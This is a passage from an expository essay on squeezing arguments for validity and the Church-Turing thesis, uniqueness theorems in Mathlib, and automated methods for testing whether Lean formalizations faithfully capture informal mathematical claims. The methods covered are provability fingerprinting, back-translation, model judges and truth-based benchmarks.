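    (step1 : ∀ s, Derivable s → Val s)
    (step2 : ∀ s, Val s → NoCounterexample s)
    (step3 : ∀ s, NoCounterexample s → Derivable s) :
    ∀ s, Val s ↔ Derivable s :=
  fun s => ⟨fun h => step3 s (step2 s h), step1 s⟩
```

The proof works for any property `Val` that satisfies steps 1 and 2. Two people who accept both steps must therefore agree on which sentences are valid, even if they would explain the word differently. Dean and Kurokawa formalize the argument more fully. They start from a weak theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is just strong enough to prove the completeness theorem, and add `Val` as an undefined term with steps 1 and 2 as axioms. If the original theory is consistent, so is the enlarged one.

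In this version, `Val` is the formal stand-in that the category argument requires, but to check whether it is faithful, people need to judge only two short sentences rather than a complete set of rules for interpreting English.

A squeezing argument persuades only people who accept its premises. Intuitionists, who reject some classical rules of inference, will reject step 1 for Frege's system. Stephen Read remarked in 1994 that they can make the argument for a logic they accept, if that logic has a completeness theorem. Field complains that the argument gives no independent reason to trust the rules, since anybody who doubted them would also doubt step 1. That would be a serious defect in a defence of classical logic, but it matters less if the question is whether a formal definition captures what classical mathematicians mean.

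### What the argument is about

Field took Kreisel to have shown that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the technical one. In *Squeezing arguments*, Peter Smith (2010) replies that there is no single intuitive notion. Untrained intuition doesn't settle whether a contradiction implies everything, as classical logicians hold, or whether the premises must have something to do with the conclusion, as relevance logicians require. It also doesn't settle whether "the cup contains H2O" follows by logic from "the cup contains water", even though the first must be true if the second is.

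Smith distinguishes three stages. People start with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. They then sharpen these ideas informally, for example by calling an argument valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Finally, they write formal definitions. The squeezing argument connects the sharpened notion with the formal definitions, but doesn't show that people were right to sharpen their ideas in this way. Smith still finds the result surprising, because the sharpened notion looks vague, leaving open how large a structure may be, yet it determines exactly which first-order arguments are valid.

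Kreisel was more confident about the informal notion. He was interested in what mathematicians had meant by validity since about the mid-nineteenth century, not in everyday talk. He granted that people know more about the notion once they have related it to formal ones, but denied that it had been vague before. Smith's relevance logician is a weak objection to that claim, because mathematicians routinely use inferences that relevance logicians reject.

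The conclusion is also only that the notions apply to the same sentences. "Has a formal derivation" doesn't mean the same as "is true in every structure". Equivalence was too weak a test for single theorems, but it is more informative about notions, because equivalent notions must agree in infinitely many cases. Replacing "valid" with "derivable" in a claim about which sentences are valid cannot change whether the claim is true. A formal result about which sentences are derivable is therefore also a result about which are informally valid.

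### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a method for deciding whether any given first-order formula is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that there is no such method. Strictly speaking, Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide this for every formula. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. The conclusion that no method exists also depends on the Church-Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method.

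The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, to reach the result in a finite number of steps. The thesis is harder to establish than its converse, which follows easily because a Turing machine's table is itself such a list.

Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's, argued that nobody could prove the thesis because the notion of an effective method is vague. Church had avoided the issue by presenting the thesis as a definition. Emil Post objected that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Turing described every possible argument for the thesis as an appeal to intuition, and "for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

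Kleene's argument would also rule out proofs that people accept. We can prove that a seven-foot man is tall even though "tall" is vague. Elliott Mendelson pointed out in 1990 that textbooks prove the converse of the thesis in a few lines, although it involves the same vague notion. Smith adds another textbook theorem about what people can calculate, that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those that one can calculate using only loops whose length is known before they start. One can list their definitions mechanically as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anybody can calculate g by following instructions, but g differs from every function on the list.

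The example also shows why a proof would be worth having. For some time, logicians thought the primitive recursive functions might be all the calculable ones, until Ackermann published a counterexample in 1928. Today the usual evidence for the thesis is that nobody has found a counterexample and that many different definitions of computability pick out the same functions. Kreisel was unimpressed by this agreement and asked what ruled out a systematic error.

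### Turing's analysis and Smith's squeeze

Turing's most important argument starts with a computer, which in 1936 meant a person who did calculations for a living. Such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little. They can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and move their attention only a limited distance at a time. Their next step depends on the symbols in view and on their state of mind, and Turing allowed only finitely many states of mind. A machine that scans several squares at once can reproduce each step of such a calculation, and an ordinary Turing machine can reproduce that machine's work in smaller steps.

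If people who calculate have these limits, the thesis follows. Gandy described this as the outline of a proof of a theorem. The doubtful part is whether people do have these limits. Gödel objected that the mind develops with use, so the number of its states might grow without bound. Turing had a partial answer in the same paper. A person who takes frequent breaks could leave a note explaining how to do the next step and how to write the next note. The note and the symbols already written then determine how the calculation continues, so there is no need to count states of mind.

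Turing's tape is another weak point, since people spread their work over several sheets, insert new ones and throw old ones away. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, avoids the problem with a less restrictive model that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky devised in the 1950s. Symbols are in cells, and labelled arrows can connect the cells in any pattern. Each step can replace one patch of the network with another of a different shape. Each procedure has fixed limits on the size of the patch, the number of arrows leaving a cell, and how far the procedure can jump to its next patch. These limits can be as large as one likes, and Smith allows patches the size of a galaxy.

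The squeezing argument then has the same form as Kreisel's. Logicians had already proved that the functions Turing machines compute are the recursive functions, which Gödel had defined by systems of equations.

1. Every recursive function is calculable by an effective method.
2. Every function calculable by an effective method is computable in the Kolmogorov-Uspensky model.
3. Every function computable in that model is recursive.

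Step 3 is a theorem. The proof assigns a code number to each arrangement of cells, symbols and arrows. Because every step changes only a limited patch, a primitive recursive function gives the code number after j steps on input n. One then searches for the first j at which the procedure has stopped and decodes the answer. This kind of search is exactly what recursive functions allow beyond primitive recursive ones.

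Step 1 is informal but nobody seriously doubts it, so the argument depends mainly on step 2. Smith defends step 2 by arguing that a procedure could fail to fit the model only if it used infinitely many basic symbols, consulted an unlimited amount of material in a single step, or jumped to a place that a person of limited abilities couldn't find. No set of instructions that anyone could follow mechanically does any of these things. The model probably also admits procedures that nobody would call effective, such as one with galaxy-sized steps, but this is harmless because step 2 requires only that every effective procedure fit the model. In general, widening the outer notion makes the informal premise safer and the theorem harder to prove. It is best to put the difficulty in the theorem because mathematicians can check its proof.

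### Deriving the thesis from axioms

Several logicians have tried to replace Turing's description with axioms. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, was the first, in 1980. He proposed four principles about machines rather than people, and proved that any device satisfying them goes through a computable sequence of states. The principles don't hold for every imaginable machine. Gandy noted that Newtonian physics allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and that some machines built with them could compute more than a Turing machine can. Wilfried Sieg then gave axioms that build on both Turing's work and Gandy's. According to Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, Sieg's axioms describe a general notion that covers the earlier devices as special cases.

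Both Gandy and Sieg represented the state of a computation as a particular kind of finite set. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, wanted to avoid any such choice, because showing that it covers every algorithm requires another appeal to intuition. They object to Kolmogorov's networks too, since not every algorithm works on a network. Informally, their four postulates are:

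1. An algorithm goes through a sequence of separate states, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a structure in the logician's sense, consisting of some objects and operations on them, and it makes no difference what the objects are made of.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step requires an unlimited search through the current state.
4. At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available, such as basic arithmetic.

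From these they prove that every function on the natural numbers that such an algorithm computes is recursive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this theorem isn't Church's thesis, because it doesn't mention effective calculability. The thesis also requires the claim that the postulates are a satisfactory account of effective methods, which seems to be the same kind of claim as the thesis. On the regress argument, this would be a failure. But the further claim can be weaker than the objection suggests. The postulates only have to be true of all effective methods, not describe them completely, because the other direction, that every recursive function is effectively calculable, is easy to show. The claim that nobody can search an unlimited amount of material in one step is also more obvious than the claim that every calculable function satisfies a system of equations of Gödel's kind.

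Saul Kripke's derivation, published in 2013, shows that the remaining premise can also be large. Kripke treats a computation as a deduction whose conclusion follows from the instructions. He assumes that the steps of any mathematical argument can be expressed in first-order logic, which logicians call Hilbert's thesis. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a formal proof of the computation's result then exists, and Turing had already shown that a machine can find every such proof. The argument is short and elegant, but it does little to answer someone who doubts that formal statements can match informal ones, because Hilbert's thesis is closely related to Chow's Formalization Thesis.

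A subtler assumption is about how people write numbers. Turing machines operate on symbols, so we have to specify which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose we write each number n as n strokes, followed by a star if the nth Turing machine eventually stops. A machine that only looks for the star would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no machine can solve. Requiring that people can compute the notation would rule this out, but it relies on the notion of computability that the analysis was meant to explain. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies, for this reason, that Turing's work analyses the intuitive notion without circularity. The problem doesn't arise in practice for decimal numerals, which everybody agrees are an acceptable notation.

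Critics and defenders disagree less than their words suggest about whether such arguments are proofs. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, insists that only the part of a squeezing argument about precise notions is mathematical, not the step linking them to the informal notion. Smith replies, in effect, that mathematicians count many arguments containing such steps as proofs. Both accept that the step is informal. Its strength depends on how evident the premises are, whatever one calls the whole argument.

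### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for the way ordinary concepts leave possible cases undecided. If an animal that looked like a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, nothing in the present use of the word "cat" would settle whether it was one. Waismann was writing about empirical concepts, but Stewart Shapiro has applied the idea to mathematics, and argues that computability was open in the same way in the 1930s. If so, Turing and Church partly decided what "computable" would mean, and no argument could show that they had described an existing notion.

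Some questions about computability had no answer because "can be computed" could mean computed by people or by machines, and in a lifetime or in unlimited time. A function whose values would take longer than the age of the universe to calculate is computable in unlimited time but not in a lifetime. Smith agrees that no squeeze could start from such an unsettled notion. His argument applies only after people have decided to consider step-by-step procedures for a person with limited abilities and to ignore limits on time and paper. Gödel, by contrast, thought the concept had been sharp all along, but that nobody perceived it sharply until Turing.

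The argument can succeed even if Shapiro is right, because a faithful statement has to match only one acceptable reading. When a notion can be sharpened in several ways, a squeeze can show that a formal definition is correct for one of them. Whether a particular author meant that one is a question about the author. Hilbert and Ackermann had already made the important choice when they asked for a procedure with finitely many operations and set no limit on time. They also seem to have recognized the answer, since they removed from the 1938 edition of their book a sentence saying that a systematic, computational treatment of logical formulas was to be expected.

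### Uniqueness theorems in a formal library

Definitions in a formal library raise the same problem. Mathlib builds each real number from sequences of fractions whose terms get closer and closer together, and counts two sequences as the same number if the difference between them shrinks to 0. Others define a real number as a cut of the fractions into a lower part and an upper part. These definitions look different from each other, and neither closely resembles a point on a line.

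Mathematicians can avoid comparing such constructions with their intuitions directly. They list the properties they want the real numbers to have:

- One can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0), and the usual laws of arithmetic hold.
- The numbers are in order, and the order fits the arithmetic, so that for instance a product of positive numbers is positive.
- Every nonempty set of numbers that has an upper bound has a least upper bound.

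A structure with these properties is called a complete ordered field. The fractions have the first two properties but not the third, because the fractions whose square is less than 2 have no least upper bound among the fractions.

Any two complete ordered fields are isomorphic, meaning that their elements can be paired off so that sums, products and order agree. Each field contains a copy of the fractions, built from 0, 1, 1 + 1 and so on by taking negatives and dividing. No element is larger than every whole number. Otherwise the whole numbers would have a least upper bound s, some whole number n would be larger than s − 1, and the whole number n + 1 would be larger than s. A fraction therefore lies between any two elements, so the fractions below an element determine it. The pairing matches each element of the first field with the least upper bound of the same fractions in the second.

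Mathlib contains a proof of this theorem and a proof that its own real numbers are a complete ordered field. The second proof is needed because, if the three conditions contradicted one another, the uniqueness theorem would hold trivially, as the early Isabelle version of quadratic reciprocity did. Together, the proofs show that if the reader's real numbers also meet the three conditions, they can differ from Mathlib's only in ways that don't affect sums, products or order. A reader who accepts the conditions can therefore ignore how Mathlib builds its numbers.

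This certificate doesn't cover division by 0, since a construction in which 1/0 = 0 also satisfies the conditions. It also requires "set" in the third condition to mean any set at all. If the word covers only sets definable by a first-order formula about arithmetic and order, the real algebraic numbers satisfy all three conditions. These are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, and they don't include π. Kreisel relied on the unrestricted reading of "set" when he used a related uniqueness theorem of Ernst Zermelo's to argue that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is definitely true or false. His argument doesn't convince logicians who doubt that "any set at all" has a definite meaning.

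The informal notion of a real number also had an open texture. Leibniz and Euler calculated with infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than every fraction 1/n, and a complete ordered field contains none. Mathematicians excluded them in the nineteenth century, when they adopted the third condition or similar ones. The theorem verifies Mathlib's definition for the resulting notion of number, which present-day textbooks use.

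### Where the method works

In each of these cases, rigorous argument replaces a hard judgment with easier ones. One decides whether a person following instructions can consult unlimited material in one step, rather than whether "recursive" captures "calculable". Anyone who rejects the result has to say which premise is false, which makes for a much better argument than a general feeling that something is missing. The premises still need informal support, but they can be so simple that hardly any competent person doubts them.

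The method needs a notion with enough evident properties and a theorem that rules out cases between them. Most notions don't have both. Every man over seven feet is tall and no man under five feet is, but no theorem shows that the men in between don't exist. The method fails even for validity in second-order logic, which is close to Kreisel's example but involves sentences that can generalize about sets of objects. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no formal system of rules derives all the valid second-order sentences, so nothing corresponds to step 3. The method works best for central notions that mathematicians have studied for a long time, such as the natural numbers, which Richard Dedekind characterized in 1888 by a uniqueness theorem of the same kind. Theorems can also support more specialized definitions, including Mathlib's definition of the Riemann zeta function.

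A new theorem or conjecture usually combines many such notions in a way that nobody has characterized by axioms. Certifying each notion separately doesn't certify the combination. For example, the swapped extreme value theorem uses the same real numbers and definitions of compactness and continuity as the faithful version. Even if each of these had a uniqueness theorem, the quantifiers in the swapped version would still be in the wrong order.

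## The case that faithfulness can be tested like a hypothesis

We can expose the error in the swapped extreme value theorem without axioms for all of analysis. The real theorem implies that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an upper bound, because the function's maximum is an upper bound. The swapped version doesn't help prove this, since it implies only that for each value of the function, some value is at least as large. This failure counts against the formal statement much as a failed prediction counts against a scientific theory. A statement that passes many such tests may still be unfaithful, but the tests give people some reason to trust it, and they can try to estimate how much.

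Several groups automated this kind of testing in 2026. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares how a candidate theorem and the intended one behave in a range of contexts, because proving them equivalent is usually infeasible. Other tests don't need a correct formal version for comparison. All these tests make mistakes, and their designers report how often, but the error rates don't show what each test would establish if it made none.

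### Provability fingerprinting

Mohammad and Sheikh start from the idea that a statement's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it. Their method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, uses probes, which are simple consequences or sufficient conditions of the informal claim. For the extreme value theorem, "every continuous function on [0, 1] has an upper bound" is a consequence. A sufficient condition is the more general theorem about functions on any nonempty compact space. For a candidate formal statement F and a set of probes, the fingerprint has two parts:

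- Φ⁺(F) = {P : T ⊢ F → P}, the probes that F implies
- Φ⁻(F) = {P : T ⊢ P → F}, the probes that imply F

Here T is Lean with Mathlib, and ⊢ means "proves". We have to test both what the formal statement implies and what implies it, because a statement that is too strong still implies everything the right one does, and one that is too weak still follows from everything that implies the right one.

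The procedure runs as follows:

1. A program makes damaged copies of the informal claim, for instance by swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis.
2. A language model writes probes that should follow from the claim but not from a damaged copy, or the reverse, and predicts the result for each.
3. A second model translates the probes into Lean, and the program discards those that Lean rejects as ill-formed.
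4. Lean's automatic tactics get 30 seconds to settle each implication.
5. The program compares the results with the predictions and computes a weighted share of matches. It accepts F at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person.

In one case, the informal claim was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the candidate formal statement omitted the requirement that the interval be closed. Testing the statement with f(x) = 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) revealed the omission, because that function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

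Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on DriftBench, their collection of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements from six areas of mathematics. (Their breakdown by area adds up to 2,132, of which 932 are faithful.) They made the unfaithful statements by applying fixed rules to correct ones. The method caught 89.6% of these while wrongly flagging 3.0% of the faithful statements. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model asked directly whether the two texts matched caught 63.3%. The paper's abstract gives 41.2% for type checking, Lean's test of whether a statement is well formed, but the results table gives 11.4% for type checking and 41.2% for a test of whether a prover could prove the statement. The table's figure for type checking is more plausible, since most misformalizations are well formed.

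These rates can be used to estimate how strongly passing a test supports a statement's faithfulness. The AI translator that Mohammad and Sheikh examined produced unfaithful statements 19.4% of the time. If the benchmark rates held for its output, a statement would have about a 2.5% chance of being unfaithful if it passed the fingerprint test, compared with 8% if it passed the language-model judge.

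These results may not hold in real use. The rules that damaged the benchmark statements target the same kinds of error as the rules that generate the probes, which probably makes the benchmark easier. The method also caught only 66% of type errors, such as using natural numbers where the claim needs real ones, compared with 94% of misplaced quantifiers. But it did well on 384 real machine translations that two experts had labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the experts was 0.77, close to the 0.81 they reached with each other, while the language-model judge reached 0.58.

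### How many probes are enough

Mohammad and Sheikh also prove a bound on the number of probes. Suppose that each probe, drawn independently, has at least a probability α of exposing a certain kind of error. Then all k probes miss it with probability at most (1 − α)^k, which is at most e^(−αk). To get this below a chosen risk δ, one needs

k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ).

For errors in types, the hardest kind, they estimate α at 0.31. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ)/α ≈ 4.61/0.31 ≈ 14.9, so 15 probes are enough.

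This assumes that the prover settles every probe. In fact Lean's tactics run out of time on about 7% of the probes they could in principle settle. Writing η for this rate, the paper corrects the guaranteed probability of detection to 1 − δ − kη. For 15 probes that is

1 − 0.01 − 15 × 0.07 = −0.06.

A lower bound of −0.06 guarantees nothing, because a probability can't be negative. Adding probes lowers the bound further, since each one adds another 0.07 to the amount subtracted. For errors in types, the highest lower bound the formula gives is about 44%, with five probes.

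The problem lies more in the formula than in the method. The formula adds up the chances of a timeout as though one timeout would ruin the test, but one successful probe is enough to expose the error. If timeouts are independent of one another and of which probes are informative, each probe has a 0.31 × 0.93 ≈ 0.288 chance of exposing the error and being settled in time. The probability that all 15 fail is then 0.712^15, or about 0.6%, which meets the original target.

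Independence is a strong assumption, though, because every query involves the same candidate F. If F uses a definition that Lean's tactics handle badly, they may time out on all 15 queries. The estimate of α is also an average over a benchmark, so the probes the model is likely to write may all miss a particular misformalization. The measured detection rates are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

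### What a perfect prover would show

Mohammad and Sheikh treat timeouts as a defect, but for claims that are already theorems their method depends on the prover's limits. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, so all theorems have the same fingerprint, and with a perfect prover the method could not distinguish the extreme value theorem from the swapped version. It could still detect the version without "nonempty", because that version is false.

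The printed algorithm has the same problem. It counts an expected consequence P against F only if the prover refutes F → P. When F is the swapped theorem and P is the claim about upper bounds, both are true, so the implication is true and no sound prover will refute it. But Lean's tactics may derive P quickly from the real theorem and fail to derive it from the swapped one within 30 seconds. The score evidently counts such failures, because Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the method's false alarms on real translations to queries that the prover left unsettled. In practice, then, the test measures whether F makes P easy to prove, which is close to what a mathematician wants to know about a theorem but doesn't match the definition of a fingerprint.

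Even this signal can disappear, because one of the tactics searches Mathlib for a theorem that finishes the proof, and Mathlib contains the fact that continuous functions on compact sets are bounded. The tactic could prove P from that fact and ignore F. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, guard against this when they compare two Lean translations of the same sentence. They require a proof in each direction and count each proof only if it uses the statement it is supposed to start from. They certified 113 of 183 pairs, and bounded proof search left the other 70 unresolved. The same requirement would make fingerprints more informative.

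### Whether the test is circular

According to one of Mohammad and Sheikh's propositions, F and the informal claim N have matching fingerprints over a rich enough set of probes exactly when T ⊢ F ↔ N. But N is an English sentence, so by the category argument the result can apply only to a formal stand-in for it. The proof of the proposition nevertheless places N, or something equivalent to it, among the probes. (The paper's own definition of faithfulness refers to a range of acceptable formal readings, which the method never writes down.)

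In practice, the stand-in for N is a list of probes that one model wrote and another translated. The expected results come from a model's reading of the claim, so even if every step worked perfectly, a pass would show only that F agrees with that reading. Suppose an exercise uses "natural number" to mean 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the model includes 0. The model could make this mistake in both the translation and the predictions, and the translation would pass. Using a different model for the predictions helps only if the models make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not treat agreement between their two model judges as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors.

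The best answer to this objection is that the probes are easier to get right than the claim. "Every continuous function on [0, 1] has an upper bound" is hard to misunderstand, and a misreading goes unnoticed only if it affects many probes consistently. A person can also read a failed probe and decide whether the prediction or the translation was wrong, which is much harder to do with a bare score. For the same reason, programmers write specifications that are simpler than the programs they describe. A shared misreading can still survive, and the only way to find out how often is to compare the results with the judgment of people who know what the author meant, as in the test on 384 real translations.

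Mohammad and Sheikh concede that no probe can detect what they call convention drift, where a formal statement departs from the conventions of the original without changing anything provable. Their example is the sentence "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", which a model formalized for monoids, structures like groups except that elements need not have inverses. They say that every probe gives the same result because the statement doesn't use inverses, but the statement is false without them. The map that adds the two entries of a pair of natural numbers has a trivial kernel, since it sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it isn't injective, since it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A probe about this map would have exposed the error.

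The Riemann hypothesis is a better example. Without the condition s ≠ 1, Mathlib's version would also cover the accidental value that the library gives the zeta function at s = 1. Because that value isn't 0, the versions with and without the condition are provably equivalent, and no probe can distinguish them. It is debatable whether the version without the condition is unfaithful. By Mohammad and Sheikh's definition, which relies on provable equivalence, it is as faithful as the original. For such cases they add a test that compares the types and keywords in F with those a program predicts from the English sentence. This test also relies on an automated reading of the claim.

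### Translating back into ordinary language

Another way to test a translation is to translate it back. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, have one model describe a formal statement in English without seeing the informal claim. A second model then compares the description with the claim, without seeing the formal statement. If the first model had read the claim "sort a list", it might describe the specification as sorting a list even if the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

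The test covered 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, including Lean and Isabelle. About a third of the pairs contain a faithful statement rewritten in a harmless way, for instance with a double negation, so that a judge can't score well just by noticing that the text was altered. The score is the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. A judge shown both texts at once scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language, and back-translation improved this by 8.2 to 9.8 points. Giving the direct judge the same list of harmless rewrites narrowed the gap to between 4.2 and 6.0 points, so roughly half of the improvement came from better instructions. When the describing model could see the claim, the share of unfaithful statements rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if the claim influences the description.

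Most of the improvement, however, came from fewer false alarms. On the Lean statements, back-translation caught 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, while the direct judge with the better instructions caught 95.9%. Amster and colleagues also tried other judges, which could see the formal statement as well as the description. The weakest gained as much as 27 points over judging directly. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored within a point of its result from a single call with the better instructions. Earlier comparisons are less favourable to back-translation. Amster and colleagues cite the 2025 system Mathesis, where back-translation scored 0.65 and direct judging 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. On DriftBench, back-translation caught 58.9% of unfaithful statements, slightly fewer than the direct judge. Back-translation seems to compensate for weaknesses in the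 judge, and may become unnecessary as judges improve.

Even with a perfect back-translation of the formal statement, readers would still have to compare two English texts, and English leaves things unstated. For example, the extreme value theorem is false if the formal statement omits "nonempty". A natural description of that false version is "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which is almost word for word the textbook's sentence, so a judge would see a perfect match. A description of the faithful version would include "nonempty", and a strict judge might object to the extra word.

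*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) makes the comparison more precise by having the judge decide separately whether the description implies the original and whether the original implies the description. If only the first implication holds, the formal statement is stronger than the original, and the judge still accepts it. This suits a library like Mathlib, which usually states theorems more generally than textbooks do.

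Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a claim into a formal language, translate the result back into English, translate that into the formal language again, and check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A computer can do this check rigorously, but it compares the formal versions with each other, not with the original claim. If the first translation swaps two quantifiers and the remaining steps are accurate, the second formal version will contain the same swap and the check will pass. They therefore describe consistency as "necessary but not sufficient" and add a check on the English texts. Even "necessary" is too strong, because a faithful first translation fails the check if a later step goes wrong. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*,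 also warn that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation.

### Judges that check one statement at a time

A judge that reads a long formalization as a whole can easily overlook one clause. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, therefore divide the work. One model judge checks whether each formal statement says what its source sentence says. Others check whether every claim in the source appears in the formalization, whether every symbol stands for something in the source or a library, and whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises. The proof assistant checks syntax and types. When a check fails, a model revises the part at fault, up to five times. (*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) divides the work more finely still, by labelling parts of a statement.)

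Xu and colleagues then ask what happens when one adds an imperfect judge to such a system. Let c be the share of problems for which the system returns a correct formalization that passes every check, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. Suppose the new judge rejects a fraction f of those correct results and passes a fraction m of the wrong ones. If the sequence of candidates stays the same, the new share of wrong results lies between

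m × w and w + c × f.

The lower limit holds because the judge can remove only the errors it catches. When the judge rejects a correct result, the system revises it and may return a wrong one. A careless judge can therefore make the output worse, which is why the upper limit is above w.

The benefit varies with the material. On miniF2F, which contains competition problems, the judge of individual statements missed 9.8% of the unfaithful items. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, it missed 73.3%, although it agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of all items. Agreement can be that high because most of the items were faithful, and a judge that accepts nearly everything will be right about those. The researchers annotated only 25 problems from each collection for this comparison, so the rates are rough. Suppose a system returns correct results for 80% of problems and wrong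 ones for 10%. A judge with the ProofNet error rates, which include rejecting 0.6% of faithful items, would leave the share of wrong results between 7.3% and 10.5%.

In the experiments, removing this judge raised the share of wrong results on ProofNet from 9.0% to 15.2%. But in most cases another language model determined which results were wrong, and it missed 72.1% of the unfaithful outputs in the annotated sample, so the true shares may well be higher. Adding judges also has limited benefit, because the judge that looks for missing claims missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the judge of individual statements had missed.

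The theory describes how errors spread through a system of checks. It assumes that each formalization either preserves the meaning of its source or doesn't, and does not explain how to tell which. Xu and colleagues describe a pass as only "audit-sufficient" because it covers just the properties the judges examine. In one case, the judges did not object when a revision added the premise that somebody was human, which was plausible but absent from the source. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines a direct judge, back-translation, numerical tests and a check for vacuous proofs, and likewise holds that no single check establishes faithfulness.

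### Tests that use only truth and falsity

Cornish and colleagues designed FaithformBench so that scoring a translation doesn't require a model to interpret it. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human annotators had found free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it wrong. An AI translator formalizes both versions, and a prover tries to prove and to refute each formal statement. If a correct step becomes a refutable statement, or a wrong step becomes a provable one, the translation is unfaithful.

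The benchmark relies on two assumptions, that the original steps are correct and the altered ones are not. Three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective, and people who checked 219 of them agreed with one of those models 95.9% of the time. A weak prover will miss unfaithful translations but won't wrongly flag faithful ones, so the benchmark gives a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest bounds of the eight systems, lower on every dataset than the best system trained specifically for translation.

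Even the general-purpose models failed in strange ways:

- One altered step falsely equated 1/(n² + 5n + 4) with 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Qwen Plus made n a natural number, for which Lean's division rounds down, so that both sides were 0 and the equation was provable.
- Another step gave the length of a line segment as 12 units when it was 13. GPT-5.2 translated this as 12 = 12.
- A third said that a customer's change equals the amount paid plus the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 included the false equation as a hypothesis as well as the conclusion, so the proof only had to repeat it.

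With a perfect prover, FaithformBench would detect every translation that turned a true claim into a false statement or a false claim into a true one, and no others. It would pass the swapped extreme value theorem because both the original claim and its translation are true. It also requires knowing in advance whether the claim is true, so it can measure a translator's reliability on settled claims but cannot check the translation of an open conjecture.

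*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to search 1,527 labelled statements for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unneeded hypotheses, without consulting the informal claims. The searches for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were labelled unfaithful. Including unneeded hypotheses raised this to 85 flags, of which 75 were correct. But these searches found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but "about the wrong thing", for example because of a misplaced quantifier. If the informal claim is true, a counterexample is therefore strong evidence that the formal statement is unfaithful, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that it is faithful.

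### Human reading as evidence

Defenders of testing can argue that human readers also make mistakes, so the fact that all these tests can fail doesn't show that only a careful human reader can establish faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers independently assess translations of university-level statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases, depending on the pair. An automatic rule accepted a translation if it was well formed and two language models both rated it at least 9 out of 10. The rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of 59 cases (91.5%). When two reviewers agreed, the rule matched their verdict about as often as the third reviewer did.

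Some of the disagreements were about what counts as stating a property. One Lean statement concerned a homomorphism, a map that respects multiplication. The statement included this property in the map's type but not in its conclusion, so two reviewers considered the translation unfaithful, while one accepted it. Other human verdicts were wrong. In Che and colleagues' strict test, the two statements that Lean appeared to flag by mistake were versions of a number theory exercise. The annotator had labelled both faithful, but both are false for n = 0, which the reference formalization excludes.

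Automatic judges go out of date as translators improve, because a larger share of their rejections are mistakes. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 of them, but a closer review found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of that review, including the review of its own translations. However, Zhang and colleagues had first checked the review procedure against human labels, and Lean proved that several pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

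The defenders are right that a person's first reading is evidence with an error rate, and that a good test can be more reliable than one reader. But tests cannot fully replace human judgment. Zhang and colleagues could report 91.5% only because people had decided which translations were faithful, and fingerprinting relied on experts' labels in the same way. Lean's counterexample at n = 0 discredits the annotator's label because people who see it agree that the exercise was never meant to cover that case. If they had said that the exercise was meant to cover n = 0, the same counterexample would have shown that the exercise was false and the translation faithful.

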